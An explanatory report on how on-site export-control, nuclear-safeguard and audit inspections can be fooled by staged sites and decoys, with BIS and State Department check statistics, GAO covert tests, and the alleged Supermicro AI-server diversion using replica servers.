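# How well on-site inspections catch decoys and staged sites, and what inspections of AI data centers would need

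## What an on-site check can prove and how it can be staged

In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit a place to check whether its owner's declaration about it is true. Export officials travel to foreign companies to see whether American goods reached the right buyer. Nuclear inspectors count fuel at reactors, and accountants watch companies count the stock in their warehouses.

Some hosts have faked what inspectors came to see. This problem now extends to AI data centers, because the United States restricts where the most capable AI chips may go and relies partly on site visits to confirm that they went to permitted locations.

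### Three kinds of visit

An end-use check is a government visit to a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are being used as the exporter declared, and by the declared user. In the United States, these checks are done by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. BIS does a pre-license check before approving an export, to see whether the buyer is real and suitable, and a post-shipment verification after delivery, to see whether the declared buyer still has the goods. Nearly all checks happen after delivery. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,786 post-shipment verifications and 54 pre-license checks for fiscal year 2025.

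The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) divides an on-site check into five steps. First, a BIS specialist picks a target using shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both before the visit. Next, an officer goes to the shipment's final destination, collects evidence and sends it back. The specialist then proposes a rating for a supervisor to approve. The last step is follow-up against violators. A favorable rating means the buyer is complying. An unfavorable rating means the officer saw signs of diversion (sending controlled goods to a buyer, place or use other than the declared one) or another breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the host refused access or the business could not be found.

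*Export Controls* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, notes that Commerce special agents can make arrests in the United States but cannot conduct investigations while abroad on a post-shipment verification.

Arms-control inspectors have firmer rights of access. They visit under a treaty or agreement to confirm that a state is keeping its promises about weapons or the materials for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. On a routine inspection, its staff check that a state's reports match the plant's records, and they verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of all the material under the agreement. The agreement gives them access, whereas a BIS officer needs the cooperation of the company and often of its government. But on a routine visit under the standard agreement, IAEA inspectors may go only to strategic points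 specified in advance and to the records.

Auditors have a narrower purpose. An accountant who signs off on a company's books wants to know whether the stock in the ledger exists. Under *AS 2510*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an auditor who issues an opinion without having observed the stock must be ready to justify that opinion. An earlier PCAOB text is more specific and ordinarily requires the auditor to be present, and to observe, test and ask questions, where a company relies solely on a physical count. The PCAOB describes these requirements as some of the oldest in its rulebook. Manufacturers also send auditors to their own customers to check whether controlled goods are where the customer claims to keep them.

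### Six questions and the deceptions that defeat them

BIS guidelines, as GAO summarized them in 2004, told officers to determine whether the goods were at the facility, whether the company could account for the entire shipment, and whether the equipment was serving its licensed use. Officers also had to watch for signs of impropriety and evasive answers. The IAEA's list for a routine inspection overlaps with this one and adds identity and composition, meaning whether the container holds what its label says. Two more questions are whether the buyer exists, which a pre-license check covers, and what happens after the inspector leaves. That makes six separate questions, and a host can use a different trick to defeat each one.

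| Question | Deception that defeats it | What the visitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site real? | Staged site | Premises that look right on the day |
| Are the goods there? | Goods borrowed from another site | Genuine goods from somebody else's stock |
| Are they the real goods? | Decoy | The right shape with the right label |
| Are they all there? | Hidden store | The declared stock, and nothing of the rest |
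| Is the host using them as declared? | Show of activity | Staff and machines at work for a few hours |
| Will they stay? | Removal after the visit | Everything in order, until the visitor leaves |

An on-site check easily exposes a fictitious buyer with no premises. GAO described a post-shipment verification in which agents went to the address on the license and found no business there. Staging a site, meaning arranging premises to look like something they are not, takes more work because the host needs a tenant, some staff and matching papers. A pre-license check is vulnerable to staging because no goods have been delivered yet, so the officer has little to examine except the premises and papers. A reactor is much harder to stage than a rented office, and the IAEA also requires design information for each nuclear facility and compares the building with it. It has the right to do this until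 it has verified that the plant is decommissioned.

Borrowed goods are troublesome because they are genuine and will pass any test of authenticity. The IAEA lists borrowing among its examples of concealment. A plant that has diverted material fills the gap with material from another plant in the same country for as long as the inspection lasts, so inspectors count the same material at both plants. To counter this, the agency inspects both plants at once or within a short time of each other. Borrowing is also a known problem in accounting. An older British and Irish standard, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, points auditors to the company's control over the movement of stock before, during and after the count.

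A decoy is an object that the host presents as the real item, such as a dummy fuel assembly or a non-working replica of a server. Decoys work for the same reason as one kind of diversion the IAEA describes, in which a plant removes material but leaves its accounts unchanged. A count of the containers still agrees with the books, so inspectors can find the loss only by measuring what is inside a container and comparing the result with the declared figure. The IAEA also grades falsification by how much material is missing. In a gross defect all or most of it is missing, in a partial defect some fraction remains, and in a bias defect only a little is missing. By that scale, an AI server with half its chips removed would be a partial defect, though it might still switch on.

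Completeness can fail in two ways. A site may hold less than the host declared, possibly for an innocent reason. GAO mentions a case in India in which agents could not inspect a whole shipment because the buyer had sent a computer to its own office in another city. The country may also hold more than the host declared, in a store that the visitor never hears about. Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on nuclear material at declared facilities. Even perfect counting there would not have revealed the undeclared material and activities that later came to light at undeclared locations in some states with full safeguards agreements. In 1993 the agency began a program to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model protocol with wider powers.

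An inspector can confirm that an item is present more easily than how it is used. GAO's examples of license conditions include a ban on connecting a machine to a wide-area network without US permission, and a requirement that a buyer use a chemical only to make pharmaceuticals. Finding the machine in the right room doesn't show whether it was on such a network last month. Of the companies that GAO visited or spoke with in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, 36 percent said that US officials had neither asked about license conditions nor tried to verify them. Three-quarters of the officials who had done the checks reported that they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics and telecommunications. Only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of their conditions, so some could have broken them without knowing it. These figures are more than twenty years old, and training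 can improve, but a host can still stage convincing activity for an afternoon.

A visit covers a few hours, and a truck can move equipment the following morning. TechSpot reported in *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (December 2026) that a server from the Taiwanese maker Gigabyte had gone to Malaysia before it turned up in Shanghai. The IAEA can narrow the gap between visits by watching a plant continuously, which is costly, or by returning at short notice on random dates. The odds that a random visit catches a move depend on how often inspectors come and how long the evidence lasts. If a host can move goods out and tidy up in a day, a yearly visit will almost never coincide with it.

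### The visitor as the weak point

A host can also steer the inspector instead of altering the goods. A guide can choose the route and do the talking, and a long lunch can leave less time for opening boxes. Having a say in who inspects helps the host even more. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes an indictment over servers from the American maker Supermicro. According to prosecutors, one defendant and the buyer's executives together controlled what auditors could get to. He also allegedly made sure that a "friendly" auditor got the job, and helped to fake leases for data-center space that the buyer did not have.

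An inspector who does not want to find anything is a worse problem than any single trick in the table, because he can make the answers to all six questions unreliable, not just one, and his paperwork will look like that of an honest visit. Review by someone who was not there is one of the few defenses. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General audited checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that evidence from BIS inspections had not gone to supervisors for review.

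### Two ways to be wrong

An inspector can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by finding one where there was none. Statisticians write β for the probability of a missed violation and α for the probability of a false alarm. The detection probability, 1 − β, is the chance that an inspection finds a violation of a given size when there is one.

The IAEA splits detection into two parts, in which the inspector has to select a bad item and the test has to identify it as bad. Suppose an inspector's sample is 90 percent likely to include a decoy, but the inspector only reads labels and would recognize a decoy one time in ten. The detection probability is then 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. A bigger sample can raise it to 10 percent at most, and raising it further requires a better test.

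False alarms also cause harm. If BIS cannot verify a company's reliability, it may scrutinize the company more closely in license reviews or name it on its Unverified List or Entity List, according to the Commerce Department's guide *U.S. Export Controls*. An honest buyer can therefore lose American suppliers because inspectors found a door locked. The IAEA generally sets α, the probability of a false alarm, at a small value such as 1 percent so that its staff do not spend their time investigating anomalies that turn out to be harmless. With the same measurements, however, a stricter threshold for raising an alarm lets more real violations through. Reducing both errors together requires more or better data.

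Suppose cheating is rare, with only 1 percent of hosts cheating. If inspectors make 10,000 visits, catch half of the cheats and wrongly accuse 1 percent of the honest hosts, they will raise 50 correct alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm is therefore more likely to be wrong than right until someone follows it up. The inspectors will also report 9,851 clean results, 50 of them for cheats, so a clean result only lowers the chance that a host is cheating from 1 percent to about half a percent.

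Each of these probabilities applies to only one kind of violation. A test that catches nine in ten decoys cannot detect a hidden stockpile, and a perfect inventory count does not show what the machines did last week. Yet BIS gives each visit a single rating, and a favorable one may be based on a close look at serial numbers or only on a polite conversation. Its published failure rates therefore combine visits that checked for different things.

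### What an AI server is, and why a box of them proves little

An AI server is a computer that holds several AI accelerators, often eight, along with the memory, networking and power supplies they need. Accelerators are chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and developers use them to train and run AI models. Companies such as Gigabyte buy the processors from the chip designer Nvidia and build them into servers. Data centers mount hundreds or thousands of these servers in racks.

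The United States requires a license to send advanced accelerators, or servers that contain them, to China or Hong Kong. BIS repeated its reasons in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November 2026. It said that enough of this computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule also requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

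Under the rule, a data center abroad now also needs a license to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, even over the internet. An operator can therefore break the rule while every server is still in its rack with the correct serial number, and truthful answers to the first four questions in the table would not reveal the violation.

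Servers stored in a warehouse are easier to fake than running ones. A running server draws power, gives off heat and answers on a network, and a host would have to fake all of that. A server in a carton does none of these things, so the visitor sees only a box of the right size, the maker's printing and a serial number sticker. Boxes can be reused and stickers can be removed. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that thousands of non-working replicas were passed off this way as servers that had already gone to China. A warehouse is also a believable place to find new servers, since a buyer may take delivery before the data center is ready. The visitor can ask the host to open a carton, but a replica in the right casing looks much like a real, unplugged server.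 Plugging it in is also difficult, because an eight-chip server can draw around ten kilowatts under load, several times what an ordinary wall socket supplies.

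## What the published results of end-use checks show

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the number of end-use checks it makes but little about their results. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of them. *Export Enforcement*, the bureau's review of calendar year 2024, gives a total of more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries. Neither total comes with a breakdown into favorable, unfavorable and unverified ratings.

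The fullest breakdown is in a May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, and it covers only part of the program. The office counted 2,988 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which BIS had marked 676 as relating mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS refuses licenses for high-risk goods going to those two countries, so its specialists concentrated on shipments that buyers elsewhere might pass on to them.

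| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

BIS told the auditors that almost 20 percent of these checks were "non-favorable" and that this demonstrated their effectiveness. But officers reported signs of a violation in only 38 of the 132 non-favorable checks, or about 6 percent of all checks. The other 94 were only unverified. Some of those buyers may well have diverted goods, and an unverified result is useful to know about before approving another license.

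The officers were also busy. BIS had 11 of them abroad in that period, plus one analyst, and sent pairs of special agents from the United States to countries the officers did not cover. Even if those agents did a fifth of the 2,988 checks, each officer would have had to make more than 100 a year, or about two a week, and do the travel and reports for each.

The State Department runs a parallel program, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defense goods that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers, and it does publish a failure rate. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg summarized the fiscal 2025 results. Two of its earlier notes, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* and *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, cover fiscal 2024 and 2019. The 2021 figures come from GAO.

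| Fiscal year | Checks started | Cases closed | Unfavorable share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not given | not given | more than 40% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 36% |
| 2025 | more than 390 | more than 350 | 27% |

Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavorable, while BIS would normally call it unverified, so comparing these shares with the 6 percent in the BIS table doesn't show whether arms buyers cheat more or whether the State Department is better at catching them. Blue Lantern checks also don't always include a visit. The State Department sends a cable to an embassy, whose staff write to the host government or another party, and it recommends a site visit, particularly for a new company.

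The recorded reasons for failure also have little to do with officers finding goods in the wrong place. In fiscal 2024, 123 cases closed unfavorably. The main reasons included 32 refusals to cooperate, 27 cases of damaging information or an unreliable party, 22 unlicensed parties and 11 sites without secure storage. Only four involved unauthorized re-export or transfer. In fiscal 2025 refusals rose to 55, against a total of roughly 95 unfavorable cases. (The listed reasons add up to more than 95, so some cases must have had several.)

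Regional rates vary too much from year to year to mean much. South and Central Asia had the second-lowest unfavorable rate in fiscal 2024, 16.7 percent, and the highest in fiscal 2025, 50 percent. But the region accounted for only 2 percent of the checks started in fiscal 2024, or about six, and 4 percent in fiscal 2025, or about sixteen, so unfavorable results at two or three companies would be enough to change the ranking.

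The published totals also depend on how applications are counted. Before fiscal 2019, the State Department's totals included every license application that a Blue Lantern finding could indirectly affect. It then began counting only applications directly relevant to the check, because the old method could include irrelevant cases and give false assurance.

### How officials choose whom to check

Neither agency picks its targets at random. According to GAO, a Blue Lantern check can start when an analyst sees a warning flag in the buyer, goods, country or shipment, when a licensing officer or another agency refers the case, or when a name matches the State Department's watch list, which held about 295,000 entities in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2021, the department started checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests, about 1.5 percent.

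Checking only suspicious buyers is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it makes the results hard to generalize. The rate of problems among the buyers checked should be higher than the rate among all buyers, though it may be lower if analysts choose the wrong buyers to check.

BIS's written targeting priorities favor goods with military uses, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the Russia and Belarus checks. Most gave no indication that they used the priorities, and one did not know them. One specialist searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment for their region. They also had not kept records of the analysis behind their choices, so an outsider cannot reconstruct why BIS visited one company and not another.

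Part of the problem is the software. The specialists work through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets. BIS designed its case system to track investigations, and it cannot combine data sources or suggest targets. The inspector general had also reported inconsistent selection methods in 2020. BIS responded with guides, but they covered data entry and did not help specialists choose high-risk shipments.

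In the May audit, the inspector general also criticized BIS for checking less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS reasonably objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that shipments of farm produce don't need national-security checks. The percentage of high-risk shipments checked would be a better measure, but BIS rejected a recommendation to work out how many of those shipments it ought to check. It said that the right level depends on each administration's priorities and on officers' access, and that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, and asked it to reconsider.

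BIS also disagreed with a recommendation to study the cost of automated targeting tools, saying it was already working on such tools as funding allowed. The inspector general accepted this and treated the recommendation as implemented. BIS agreed to the other four recommendations, which cover written procedures, training, systematic targeting and supervision of follow-up.

### What the files contained

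The auditors examined 157 of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks. They included all 38 unfavorable and all 94 unverified checks, and used their judgment to choose 25 of the 544 favorable ones. The case system was missing shipping records or evidence from the visit for 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent. When asked, specialists produced more documents for 79 of those. For seven checks they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report.

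The 71 percent does not describe all 676 checks, because the sample consists mostly of failures. The small number of favorable files is a more serious limitation for studying decoys. A host who fools an officer gets a favorable rating, so successful deceptions would be among the 544 favorable checks, and the auditors looked at only 25 of those. They were also checking whether documents supported the rating, and good documents could not show whether an officer had looked at a real machine or a dummy.

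Missing evidence makes deception easier to sustain because supervisors base the final rating largely on the trip summary, and they cannot notice a wrong serial number if they never see the photographs.

### What happens after a failed or refused check

BIS guidance requires the specialist to open an investigative lead after an unfavorable rating. After either an unfavorable or an unverified rating, the specialist must also put the parties on an internal watch list, which BIS uses to give extra scrutiny to license applications.

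The Unverified List publicly names foreign parties whose bona fides BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. Exporters cannot use license exceptions to ship to a listed company, and before sending it goods that need no license, they must get a signed statement from the company about how it will use them. The Entity List is stricter, because exporters need a license to send a listed party the goods specified in its entry, and BIS often refuses. Those goods can include everything that BIS regulates. BIS added more than 340 parties to the Entity List in 2024 on nominations from its enforcement arm, though not all of those nominations started with a site visit.

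In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for cases where a foreign government prevents a check, even if the company is willing. If the government has prevented the check for 60 days after the request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Because the company is the one listed, it has a reason to lobby its government to allow the check.

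Penalties like these matter for detection because a host can always refuse a check. If the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for being caught, a sensible diverter will refuse and never need a decoy. In the Russia and Belarus cases, refusing often had little consequence. BIS put none of the 29 unverified cases from fiscal 2022 on the Unverified List, and only 8 of the 65 from fiscal 2023. Listing is not mandatory, but specialists conceded that they should have nominated parties in 19 more cases. In one, a company had not responded to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

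The internal watch list did not work much better. Of the 94 unverified cases, BIS added 26 parties promptly, 53 after delays of 60 to 706 days, and 15 not at all. It added 19 of those 53 only after the auditors asked about them, and attributed the lapses to the workload at the height of the new sanctions. Seven of the 38 unfavorable cases had no investigative lead.

The cases BIS does pursue generally take four to five years, so the auditors gave up on assessing how well it prosecutes violators. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened on exports to Russia or Belarus during the audit period.

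### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong, the more relevant record for AI chips. BIS approved 642 verifications in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, roughly one for every 14,600 of the about 9.3 million exports to the two places. BIS's objection to using total exports as the denominator applies here too, since the 9.3 million include many harmless goods.

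| Fiscal year | Verifications approved | Exports for each verification (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

The number of verifications almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began the week before BIS announced its deadlines for blocked checks. The timing suggests that the threat of listing worked, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that year, which would have made visits easier anyway.

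The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in the case system. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, covering goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 were past their deadlines, although officers had made most of the visits. Specialists have 10 days after receiving a favorable result from the officer to submit it to a supervisor, and five days for an unsatisfactory one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, including eight for two years or more. As a result, specialists had failed to open leads in five cases and had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list in 13.

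BIS managers learned about the 99 cases from the auditors. The case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors would have had to go through the files one by one. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which were to monitor each verification routinely and to report regularly to the head of enforcement. It disputed the wording of the overall finding, that it "has not taken adequate action" on export controls for China and Hong Kong, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The inspector general agreed, but called them the primary way BIS verifies that goods have not been diverted.

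### Why an unfavorable rate is not a detection rate

The failure rate of end-use checks depends on how many hosts are cheating, how many of the cheats the officers catch, and how often the officers wrongly fail an honest host. It therefore isn't safe to treat a high rate as a sign of good inspection, as BIS does in defending its Russia and Belarus checks, or a low rate as a sign of good compliance.

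Write *p* for the share of checked hosts who are diverting goods. With β and α again standing for the chances of a miss and a false alarm, the expected unfavorable rate is

*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α

An agency sees only the result of this sum. If three agencies each make 1,000 checks and give 60 unfavorable ratings, each has a rate of 6 percent.

| | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|
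| Diverters among the 1,000 hosts | 75 | 300 | 20 |
| Share of diverters caught | 80% | 20% | 55% |
| Diverters caught | 60 | 60 | 11 |
| Honest hosts wrongly failed | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Unfavorable ratings | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Diverters missed | 15 | 240 | 9 |

The three agencies' annual reports would look identical, even though Agency B passed 240 diverters, 16 times as many as Agency A, and most of the companies Agency C failed did nothing wrong.

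The same arithmetic applies to the real figures, in which BIS rated 38 of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks unfavorable. If there were no false alarms, the number of diverters BIS missed depends on how often officers caught them. If they caught nine in ten, about 42 hosts were diverters and BIS missed four. If they caught one in ten, 380 were diverters and BIS missed 342. The published ratings are compatible with either, since the other 638 checks were rated favorable or unverified, and a successfully staged visit would be rated favorable.

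Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The share of Blue Lantern checks with unfavorable results fell from 36 to 27 percent, which may mean that buyers behaved better, that analysts chose less risky cases, or that cheats improved their paperwork. The results also don't cover the buyers that nobody visited, who are the great majority.

More checks of the same sort would make the 6 percent figure more precise but would not distinguish Agency A from Agency B. That requires sending inspectors to hosts whose true status is already known and counting the inspectors' mistakes. The auditors in the two Commerce audits interviewed staff and reviewed files, but they did not plant a false buyer or otherwise run such a test.

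### Tests with fictitious companies

GAO has set up fake buyers in a different field, the licensing of radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies in the United States to possess this material, which hospitals and industry use and which terrorists could scatter with a "dirty bomb." The NRC lets many states do the licensing. An official who visits an unknown applicant has much the same job as an officer on a pre-license check.

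GAO's first attempt at this, in 2007, used two fictitious businesses with post office boxes for addresses. One regulator issued a license. GAO withdrew the other application after the examiners said they would first visit the company's office, because the company didn't have one.

For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies, leased vacant space for each in an industrial or office park, and applied for licenses to hold a radioactive source just below the threshold for tighter security rules. Two applications went to state regulators and one to an NRC regional office. GAO deliberately left the spaces bare so that each company would fail a properly conducted visit.

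Two regulators refused. One asked detailed questions about the business and its past experience, which the investigators struggled to answer, and requested documents they could not supply, such as a state business license. The day after the visit, the regulator's officials contacted the company because they could not verify the work history of the company's radiation safety officer, which GAO had made up.

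Officials refused the other application mainly because of the building. They wanted a secure storage container and safety placards in place before issuing a license. They noticed that the facility drawings were wrong and that there was no garage door, and asked how the company would get the source to its truck.

The remaining regulator approved the application, and its official handed over the paper license at the end of the visit, after accepting written and oral assurances that the company would later build facilities, hire qualified staff and set up secure storage. GAO then got one vendor to commit to selling it a source, altered the license, and got a commitment from a second vendor. Together the two sources would have reached the more dangerous category that GAO's company had no permission to hold.

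The NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that all three regulators used essentially the same guidance. They differed in how hard their visiting staff pressed the applicants. Previous performance reviews would not have predicted which regulator would fail, either. The one that issued the license was rated satisfactory in every area of its latest review and used a longer application form than the others. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff.

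Site visits caught two of the three fake companies, a detection rate of 67 percent, but three trials are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 99 percent. If that interval applied to an agency that rated 6 percent of its checks unfavorable and had no false alarms, the true share of cheats among its hosts could be anywhere from 6 to about 64 percent.

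The 67 percent figure may also overstate how often inspectors would catch a determined host, because the test sites were empty rooms. A diverter with money at stake could furnish an office, hire a receptionist and have someone confirm an employment history by phone. The regulator that asked for a container and placards in effect told the applicant what to buy before the next visit. GAO included no genuine start-ups in the test, so it did not measure how often the stricter regulators would turn away an honest applicant with an unfinished building.

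The NRC responded with more training and, in 2019, guidance that requires an in-person visit to every unknown applicant. GAO considers that enough to close its recommendation on visits. GAO has not published a repeat of the rented-premises test under the new guidance, so it is unknown whether the visits improved.

GAO's next covert test avoided the site visit. For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licenses for shell companies and used copies of them to buy radioactive material from two American vendors. The vendors did not have to check the licenses with the regulator for that quantity, and they shipped the material. GAO refused both deliveries so that the material went straight back.

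A third purchase, from a foreign vendor, failed because the vendor asked the state regulator whether the license was real. US rules did not require the vendor to check, and it stood to lose the sale. The regulator recognized the forgery, which two sellers had missed, and contacted the FBI. The FBI then contacted GAO.

GAO recommended in 2016 that sellers be required to make this check. The NRC's commissioners split 2–2 on a proposed rule in March 2024, so it did not go ahead, and the agency had not changed its position as of March 2026. GAO (2026) also reports that the NRC still has not added security features to ensure that buyers use only valid licenses.

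## Three AI server cases, 2024 to 2026

A real diverter may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, unlike GAO's fictitious companies, which rented bare rooms and had little to lose. Criminal investigations give some idea of how much work such a host will put into fooling a visitor. They are a biased sample, because a host who fooled every visitor and left no evidence would never come under investigation. Three investigations between 2024 and 2026 involved AI servers or chips that somebody had gone to check on. The one with the most public detail concerns servers made by Supermicro.

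### How the Supermicro scheme allegedly worked

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to unlawfully divert AI servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer." The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, ordered servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. To get the orders approved inside Supermicro, the defendants and Company-1's executives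 allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

According to the Justice Department's statement, everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025 was worth $2.5 billion. News reports often give that total as the size of the diversion, but the statement gives a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. New export restrictions were due to start on May 13. According to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026), Liaw had texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

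In Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), unnamed sources identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort, and name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several final customers. The indictment names neither, and Quartz (2026) notes that US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and says its data centers have never used banned Nvidia chips. If Bloomberg's sources are right, an officer who checked only whether the buyer was a real business would have found that it was.

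Company-1 was already Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases. As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Supermicro's targeting therefore worked better than BIS's often does, and the visits gave it a chance to confirm its suspicion.

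### One guilty plea and two open cases

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges prosecutors announced in March. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, any cooperation terms are undisclosed and Sun's sentencing is set for September 8, 2027.

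Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the delay came after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro and argued that the documents could help the defense. Chang has not appeared in court.

Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those four counts. It does not prove every text message and warehouse scene described in the indictment, or that Liaw or Chang is guilty. The details of the three visits therefore remain allegations, although photographs support some of them.

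### Late 2024: the "friendly" auditor

In late 2024, Supermicro's compliance team began the audit for which Chang allegedly arranged the "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee. Chang and Company-1's executives knew about the visit beforehand.

The prosecutors' public statements do not describe what this auditor examined. The earliest replicas they date are from August 2025, so replicas may not have been needed to pass the 2024 audit. Plugging in a server would have exposed a replica, but only if the auditor had been willing to do it. Supermicro needed someone outside Chang's influence to choose the auditor, or at least to choose which servers to test and look at the raw results.

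The false data-center leases that Chang allegedly helped produce purported to show where Company-1 would run so many machines, which an honest auditor would also have asked. A lease is easy to forge, but it is harder to prepare for an auditor who visits the address and calls the building's owner, because the owner may not be part of the scheme.

### August 2025: 2,107 units in three warehouses

A more rigorous audit followed in August 2025. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, Sun said the staging would need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The replicas allegedly stood in the warehouses where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases.

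The hosts clearly knew the date and the locations, and they may not have needed long to prepare. If two workers took 20 minutes to unpack, label and repack each unit, 100 people could have prepared 2,107 units in about 14 hours, assuming the replicas were already there.

The figure of 2,107 units in three warehouses comes from a text Sun sent Liaw after the audit, so it is the host's own count. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. That same month, a broker sent him a Justice Department press release about other arrests for chip smuggling. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and carried on.

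Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports that Sun provided photos and videos of the staged servers to one of the compliance auditors, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. Instead of inspecting the servers in person, this auditor worked from the host's own images of servers the host had chosen.

A replica would have failed almost any test that required a working machine. The auditor could have had a few servers taken to a suitable power supply and switched on, then compared the serial number stored in each machine with the one on its label. Attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key, would have been a stronger test. Removing the lid might have been enough, unless the replicas also imitated the inside. Comparing the labels with Supermicro's sales records would have proved very little, since anyone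 with the records can print matching labels.

The total was also worth checking. At $350,000 each, a plausible price for an eight-chip server, 2,107 servers would be worth about $740 million, and Company-1's purchases over the two years would have come to roughly 7,100 servers. Some of those orders came after August, and Company-1 may have claimed that others were already installed in data centers, but an auditor would have needed to ask where the rest were. If most of the units were fake, testing whether even a small random sample worked would very likely have caught replicas.

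### December 2025: the government's check

In December 2025 a BIS officer came to one of Company-1's rented warehouses for a post-shipment verification. Sun and another broker had prepared for the visit with some of the same dummies used in August. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this work, and the Justice Department published stills. Sun allegedly met the officer, posed as "Michael," an employee of Company-1's law firm, answered questions and made false statements.

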